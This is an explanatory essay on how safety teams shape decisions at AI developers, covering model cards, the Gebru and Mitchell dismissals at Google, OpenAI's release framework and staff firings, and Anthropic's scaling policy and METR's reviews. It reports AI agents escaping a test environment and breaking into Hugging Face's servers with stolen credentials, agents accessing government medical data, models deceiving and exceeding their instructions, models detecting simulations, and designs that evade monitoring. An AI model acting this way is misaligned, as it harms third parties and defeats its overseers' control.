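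A test can still be useful despite a high correlation, because a model that repeats fewer false beliefs about medicine is safer whatever the reason for the improvement. But the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the safety team contributed anything. Comparing two versions of the same model works better. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, and since the two differed only in the extra training, that training probably caused the improvement.

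Sycophancy is a better test of a safety team's work because the more capable models scored worse on it, so a developer can't expect to improve the score just by training a larger model.

### Model cards

The model card, another widely adopted product of this kind of work, came from researchers at Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages with every model, covering its intended uses, how they tested it and where it fails. They were responding to serious faults that people had discovered only after release. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and later helped to show that such systems made more errors with darker-skinned women.

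A single accuracy figure can hide a system's poor performance for a smaller group. If a system is right 99% of the time for 900 people and 70% of the time for the other 100, its overall accuracy is still about 96%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted model cards to report results separately for different groups, and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists many kinds of reader for a model card. A programmer might use it to choose between models, a regulator to see how a system could fail, and someone harmed by a system to seek a remedy. A card also required little of developers, who did not have to reveal their training techniques, change a faulty model or delay its release.

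Model cards spread widely, and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offers a tool for writing them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which gives developers a commercial reason to write one.

The large AI developers now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in March 2023, was about 60 pages, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, was about 120. System cards deal less with how accurate a model is for different groups and more with whether it could help someone build a weapon or might deceive its users. The developer still chooses what to disclose, and it can describe a serious fault in the card and release the model the same day.

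### The dispute at Google

Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, two of the nine people who proposed model cards, led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models. According to VentureBeat, which obtained a draft, they questioned whether building these models was wise and asked who benefited and who was harmed. Google was already using such a model in its search engine. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, and by early December she had left the company.

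Google said that Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" (MIT Technology Review, 2020). He said that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google was unwilling to meet them. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he also complained that the paper ignored relevant research and that Google had received it one day before the deadline instead of the standard two weeks.

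Gebru says Google fired her. By her account in Data Center Dynamics, she refused to retract the paper without further discussion and said she would leave after an appropriate time if there was none. Google accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her email. She told Fortune (2020) that her managers objected to a message accusing Google of paying lip service to diversity, which she had written. They called it "inconsistent with the duties of a manager".

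In all the accounts, Google wanted the paper withdrawn and Gebru set conditions for staying, but the accounts differ on whether this amounted to resigning. Dean's criticism of the paper may have been sincere, but the conference's own reviewers accepted it. The paper appeared in March 2021 at the same conference series that had published the model cards paper two years earlier.

More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter, and the team asked Google to reinstate Gebru at a higher level. Google instead put another executive, Marian Croak, in charge of responsible AI and promised to adjust its policies on research and diversity, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021).

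Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after investigating her for five weeks. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Outsiders can't check the accusation about the files. Mitchell said Google was punishing the team for the trauma Gebru's firing had caused, according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Google had lost both leaders of the team within three months, but developers kept using model cards, which the two had helped to invent.

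Google could publish model cards without changing its plans. The paper was much more threatening because it questioned whether Google should be building large language models at all.

### Who carried the risk of objecting

Gebru and Mitchell were unusually prominent, but interviews with less famous staff suggest that they also took a risk by objecting. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who worked on ethics at technology companies, either as part of their job or as a personal mission. All the companies had more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California. Nearly all interviewees said that public pressure was a main reason their roles existed.

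Metcalf and colleagues found that three beliefs limited what these staff could do: that the industry's talented people can judge ethical questions for themselves, that every problem has a technical solution, and that the market decides what is possible. Working within these beliefs helped staff fit in but made it harder for them to object. One staff member said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". That argument supports work to prevent a scandal, but it is little help in objecting to a profitable product whose harms the public may never notice.

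Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at daily work in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They contacted over 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom were or had been responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. Coworkers usually reacted well to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money, and executives expected those managers to launch on schedule. A former employee said it was "risky" to be very loud about slowing things down.

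Ethics staff adapted by using the product teams' language. One interviewee, Kate (the names are pseudonyms), rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product, which made them willing to listen. As at NASA before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to stop. James, an intern at a company that made money from keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence.

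Frequent reorganisations made matters worse. James had three managers in three months. The health physicists at Eastern had spent years getting to know the laboratories they oversaw. Authority based on such relationships is hard to build when the teams keep changing.

Without the authority to stop a launch, staff had to take a personal risk to object. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected that a serious problem around a launch would force him to become a whistleblower without any protection. Interviewees said the pressure was often greater for people from marginalised groups, who were more likely to feel they had to speak up, and several mentioned what had happened to Gebru.

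The interviewees may not be typical. Many of those who declined to take part cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and the study may also have attracted people with complaints. Both studies predate the rapid growth of AI developers that followed ChatGPT, and they mostly concern fairness and social harm rather than catastrophic risks. But Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

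A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with a more formal process. Product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any use it classed as sensitive. Staff mostly liked this, and many pointed to security and privacy reviews as a model. Under this process, ethics specialists can raise problems as part of their job, before the team has set a launch date.

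## OpenAI's safety teams and release decisions

Since December 2023, OpenAI has had a written procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. In late September 2026 the company cancelled a model that had done badly in its safety tests, and by 1 October it had dismissed three of its safety researchers.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to find a way to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 human feedback study. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over the four years.

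This was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the amount would equal 2.5% of the total after three years. In May 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to 20%. Fortune cited about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its chips between teams, so outsiders can't check the report.

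Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining staff into other research groups. In October 2024 it also closed a team that studied how ready the company and the world were for much more capable AI.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts, and that the company had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

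### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides on a release. It appears to be the latest public version, although OpenAI announced plans in August 2026 to change it. The framework covers AI that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

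A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified those safeguards. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

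| | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews test results and safeguards, and recommends whether to release | Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it |
| Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | The board can reverse the decision |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions, demands reports and can delay a release | Depends on the company for information |

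The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, does not have the authority to stop a release. The Preparedness Framework rules out a "filibuster", so the group can't delay a release by refusing to make a recommendation. The group is also supposed to reduce risk with as little disruption to the company's work as possible. The FDA's safety office was in a similar position, since it could review a drug but not withdraw it.

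The board's committee has the authority to stop a release. OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. That October, the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure its business on terms that let the committee halt a release even when the risk thresholds would permit the release. Soon afterwards, the committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it could request delays. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

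In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. Its threshold for harm is much lower than the earlier framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not release the model. For details of who decides, the document refers readers to the earlier framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach.

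The new laws left the chief executive in charge of releases but made the written rules more binding. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. OpenAI must also publish its reasons for any important change to the new document within 30 days, after presenting the change to the board's committee.

OpenAI has put part of the burden of proof on the people who want to release a model. It says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. But crossing a threshold only means that the model needs safeguards, and the chief executive still decides whether they are good enough.

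The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI has to say publicly that it is doing so, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse than Lehman's practice of raising its limits, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

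### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of this procedure concerns releases, but OpenAI's most serious known incident happened during a test. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

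OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

The Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to assess a model during development if its forecasts suggested a severe risk at that stage, so a poor forecast could leave a dangerous model unexamined. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

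A few weeks later OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess such risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Constantin (2026) covers both versions in *OpenAI preparedness team* and notes that they agree on one point, that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together, which would matter most for a model that combined them, for example by using its hacking skills to avoid supervision. OpenAI might answer that the Safety Advisory Group and Jain still see everything, but they depend on what the separate teams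 report.

### The training pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it says it restarted on 28 August.

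OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research from the pauses. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that it did not need to slow down.

The safety team's share of the credit is harder to judge. OpenAI doesn't name anyone who asked for the pauses, and the break-in would have pressured any company to act, as the Code Red worm pressured Microsoft.

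One of OpenAI's new rules applies when its monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary. The monitoring system alerts staff from the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says they do not have to persuade an executive before pausing.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. That is much less than 20% of OpenAI's total computing power, but it may be a more dependable commitment than the 20% OpenAI promised to Superalignment. Executives could turn down that team's requests for chips one at a time, whereas under the new rule a training run that needs monitoring can't go ahead without it.

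OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying that it might be Critical. It is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting its largest run, which can reasonably count as specifying those safeguards. But some Astra training continued under stricter controls in the meantime. OpenAI was also writing requirements for a model it already had and wanted to release, whereas Microsoft's teams set their bug bar at the start of a project.

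On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In another case, OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian government medical data, and the company seems to have waited weeks before telling officials.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI describes its safety rules for research, internal use and public release, and acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. According to a Japanese report on the paper, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output in research within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. That is fast enough to limit many accidents if someone with the authority to give the instruction notices the problem and is willing to act.

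### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the report the same day, and Jain explained the decision. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it did not check back for further directions.

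Jackson's account includes no scores or pass mark, so readers can't tell how far the model fell below the standard. They also can't tell whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results.

The Preparedness Framework did not make the cancellation automatic, because it has no threshold for deception. It lists several arguments OpenAI can use to show that a highly capable model won't cause severe harm on its own initiative, including that the model shows very little sign of deception and that it reliably follows instructions. Jain's description of GPT-6.1 Astra undermines both. But the framework also lets OpenAI rely on close supervision or on restricting what a model can do, so the company could probably have made a case for release.

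OpenAI has not said publicly who made the decision. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had chosen, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The board's committee could also have stepped in. Jain may have recommended the cancellation, decided on it with Altman's authority, or only explained it to reporters.

Whoever made the decision, this is one of the clearest cases of a safety team influencing a release. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of safety test results the day before DevDay, its annual event for software developers. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI may also have had other motives, because another incident after such a summer would have been very damaging. Jackson considers whether OpenAI was trying to make its technology sound impressive, but notes that investors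 were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

The setback was limited, however, because OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to build later versions on it. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter, so customers waited only weeks for a new model. The company would have found it much harder to accept a test result that ended the whole Astra line.

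GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, also raised some doubts. In early September, OpenAI had described it as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect the simulation, so it might have behaved differently in real use. Still, the results gave outsiders reason to wonder how GPT-6 Astra had passed OpenAI's tests when its successor had not.

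Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should make such decisions, because the next company under commercial pressure may choose differently. A government reviewer would face less of that pressure, though the FDA's experience suggests that it also needs to consider its staff's warnings.

### The three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

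Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce this kind of safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Wang lost her job within three days of its publication.

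OpenAI said that the three people it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October it added that it had acted after an investigation and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

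A company has good reasons to enforce such policies. Details of how OpenAI contains its models could help an attacker, and executives need to be able to discuss confidential matters by email. Employers also often avoid publishing evidence against named former staff, both for legal reasons and to protect those people's privacy. OpenAI's silence about the details therefore doesn't show that it had no case.

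Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, published on 8 October. They addressed it to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. They say they acted within the company's working norms at the time.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". According to the letter, nobody had run an investigation like this before, the company was developing its policies as the work went on, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

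Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to human inspection. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

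All three deny being the sources for an article in The Information, a technology news site, about a new design that would make models harder to monitor. They argue that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also mention a rumour that they shared a memo meant for the board, and say OpenAI never raised the rumour with them.

OpenAI and the researchers agree that Wang opened an executive's email, Balesni shared documents outside the company, and Korbak talked to METR. They disagree about whether the three had permission and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the researchers say the rules were still changing.

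OpenAI has not published the policies it says they broke, the findings of its investigation, or the name of whoever made the final decision. It is also not public whether other employees had done similar things and kept their jobs. That information would be especially useful because it would help show whether OpenAI enforces these policies against everyone or only against its critics.

OpenAI gave a similar answer about Aschenbrenner in 2024, when it also denied that his safety concerns had led to his dismissal. Google likewise accused Margaret Mitchell of taking confidential documents. These similarities could mean that AI companies use information rules to remove critics, or that safety researchers have more opportunities to break the rules because they often work with outsiders and handle sensitive material.

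### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports covered the resignation and reported OpenAI's response that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

The training pauses and the cancellation support that reply. But staff can be afraid to object even at a company with stricter controls, so the reply doesn't fully answer a complaint about culture. Robinson's view deserves some weight because the person in charge of safety reports has to get information from many teams and can see what the company leaves out. Still, one resignation is limited evidence about a company of thousands.

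### Stopping a model and losing three researchers

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him in person that the company no longer trusted him. OpenAI had used that title for Jain in August, so Jain, who explained why GPT-6.1 Astra was unsafe to release, seems also to have delivered at least one of the dismissals. Jain has to present the safety staff's findings to Altman and also enforce the company's rules among those staff. These duties conflict only when the company thinks someone on the safety team has broken the rules.

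Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also left OpenAI in control of the evidence. Its own staff ran the tests, its leaders interpreted them, and it chose which results to describe. The researchers' work with METR and other companies, by contrast, gave information to people OpenAI could not direct. A company preparing to sell shares might easily become both more careful about its models and more protective of its information. This would fit both OpenAI's account, in which the researchers broke reasonable rules, and the researchers' account, in which the company punished them for being open.

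Korbak and Balesni depended heavily on relational authority. Korbak needed the trust of METR's investigators, and Balesni needed the trust of his own executives and of people at competing companies. Unlike the health physicists at Eastern, the two researchers had no formal authority. Their understanding of what was normal did not protect them once the company decided they had broken its rules.

Under the Preparedness Framework, employees may report suspected violations and ask for a summary of test results, but the people who produce those results still work for managers who answer to the chief executive. After the Columbia accident, investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to have its own funding to avoid this kind of dependence. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also lack the security of long appointments.

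If safety staff become afraid to speak up, the effect on releases may take a while to appear. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were useful because someone was willing to report a bad result shortly before launch. According to the letter, the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to do the same. So far the main evidence for this comes from the three people OpenAI dismissed, who have an obvious interest in the matter but know those colleagues well.

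The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, and to write down how employees may deal with them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. Altman had promised this kind of access on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the letter may have had little to do with the pilot. The pilot's published protocols include a section on discussions with employees, which Korbak did not have when he was METR's contact.

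## Anthropic's scaling policy and its training delay

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although nothing had gone wrong. Its rival OpenAI, by contrast, had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to release it. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 it became the first large developer to publish a frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy originally included a promise to pause, but Anthropic dropped that promise nine months before announcing the delay.

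### If-then rules

Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023 and modelled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the protections a model would need at each one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

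ASL-3, for example, applied to a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Such a model needed filters that were hard to get around and security that would stop most criminals from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a copy without the filters. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted a release with weaker protections.

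The policy also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model had reached a threshold and whether to release it. The officer also interpreted the policy and received reports from staff who thought the company had broken it. Before a release, the officer and the chief executive had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need either body's approval. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

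The Trust is a small group of people who hold no shares in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board. The trustees could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that would take far too long to delay a launch. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

Sam McCandlish, the officer in 2026, and Jared Kaplan, who held the post before him, are both founders of Anthropic. A founder can probably say no to the chief executive more safely than Lehman's chief risk officer could. But founders own shares in the company, so they too lose money if a model doesn't go on sale.

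### The warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2025 that safety staff had warned Amodei, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the model might help someone make bioweapons. Anthropic's policy required it to decide whether the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. It concluded that the model had not, and released it on 24 February 2025 with ASL-2 protections. Anthropic said in the system card that the model had given people some help in trials of related tasks, that the next model had a substantial chance of needing ASL-3, and that it was speeding up work on filters.

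Anthropic released the model despite the warning and kept it at the same safety level, but the warning seems to have affected what the company did next. When it released Claude Opus 4 that May, it used ASL-3 protections for the first time. In one small trial, participants planning how to acquire a bioweapon averaged 63% with Opus 4's help and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic's policy called for the protections because the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so.

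When Anthropic's researchers tested an early version of the kind of filter ASL-3 uses, it added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. The filters also block some legitimate questions from biologists. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks without proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, which is fairly good evidence that safety work had influence at the company. Much of that influence came from the rule, which Anthropic, like Microsoft with its bug bar, had adopted before anyone knew which product it would affect.

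Anthropic also relaxed the rule slightly. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by certain employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Few companies could reliably stop such an employee, so the new standard may have been more honest. But the timing made it look as though Anthropic had fitted the standard to the security it already had.

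### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, and had amended it four more times by July.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and release | No general promise to pause |
| Strictest protections | Anthropic's own obligations | Partly recommendations for the whole industry |
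| Public documents | Reports on individual models | Regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Outside review | Anthropic asks experts for comments | Rules on choosing reviewers and on their timing and access |

MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, gives three reasons for the change. The thresholds were blurrier than Anthropic had expected, governments were slow to regulate, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements of the highest levels alone. The last point has some support from the research organisation RAND, which had written that the strongest protection for model weights was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

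Kaplan gave TIME magazine a more commercial reason, saying it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". TIME reported that the company would still consider a delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter, policy director of METR, the non-profit that had investigated OpenAI's break-in, saw an early draft. He welcomed the greater openness but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds, though blurry, had provided such moments.

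Anthropic had a reasonable point about promises it might be unable to keep, since Lehman's supposedly unbreakable limits did not protect the bank. But Anthropic can make the argument about competitors whenever a pause would be expensive, which is when a promise to pause matters. The new policy requires Anthropic to explain its risks to the public in more detail, but gives it more freedom to proceed despite them.

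### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

One remaining threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the July 2026 version of the policy sets two conditions for this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

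METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying this acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had about two and a half full-time people on the study, who held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented".

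METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. Its numerical estimates relied on an index that combines scores from many tests:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
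| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

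Researchers have to work much more than twice as fast to double a company's rate of progress. Cotra explains that a model's capability depends on how much computing goes into training and how efficiently the training method uses it. Suppose each contributed half of the old rate of progress. If computing grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ + 3 × ½ = 2.

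Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works for METR but did not take part in the assessment, puts the required increase at 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 now that researchers have used up some of the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

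Faster research could make a safety team's job harder even if no single model is more dangerous than expected. New models arrive sooner, and the staff who test them may not have sped up as much as the staff who build them.

### The August risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its own assessment of this acceleration in a Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

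METR calculated from the private report's figures that one early indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate by Anthropic's central estimate, but the threshold in the company's policy was 2, so readers had strong reason to want to know how close it was. The engineers' warning about cold O-rings had similarly lost detail before it reached NASA headquarters.

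METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and had told investors a few days earlier that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR may have led Anthropic to admit this sooner, but Anthropic's earlier warning to investors suggests it was close to doing so anyway.

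### What an outside reader adds

METR's reviews show that an outsider can find weaknesses in a company's evidence even when it agrees with the company's conclusion. In its review of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and crude answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

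Anthropic's own staff could have noticed all of this, and some may have. But they would have had to persuade colleagues who wanted to finish the report, and unlike METR, they couldn't have published their objections if they lost the argument. METR could also compare the private August report with the public one and say publicly that the two differed in emphasis. An employee could hardly have done that without breaking confidentiality.

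Anthropic still controlled the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. These terms were better than those of a smaller review published two weeks earlier. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it entirely, although the company made no redactions.

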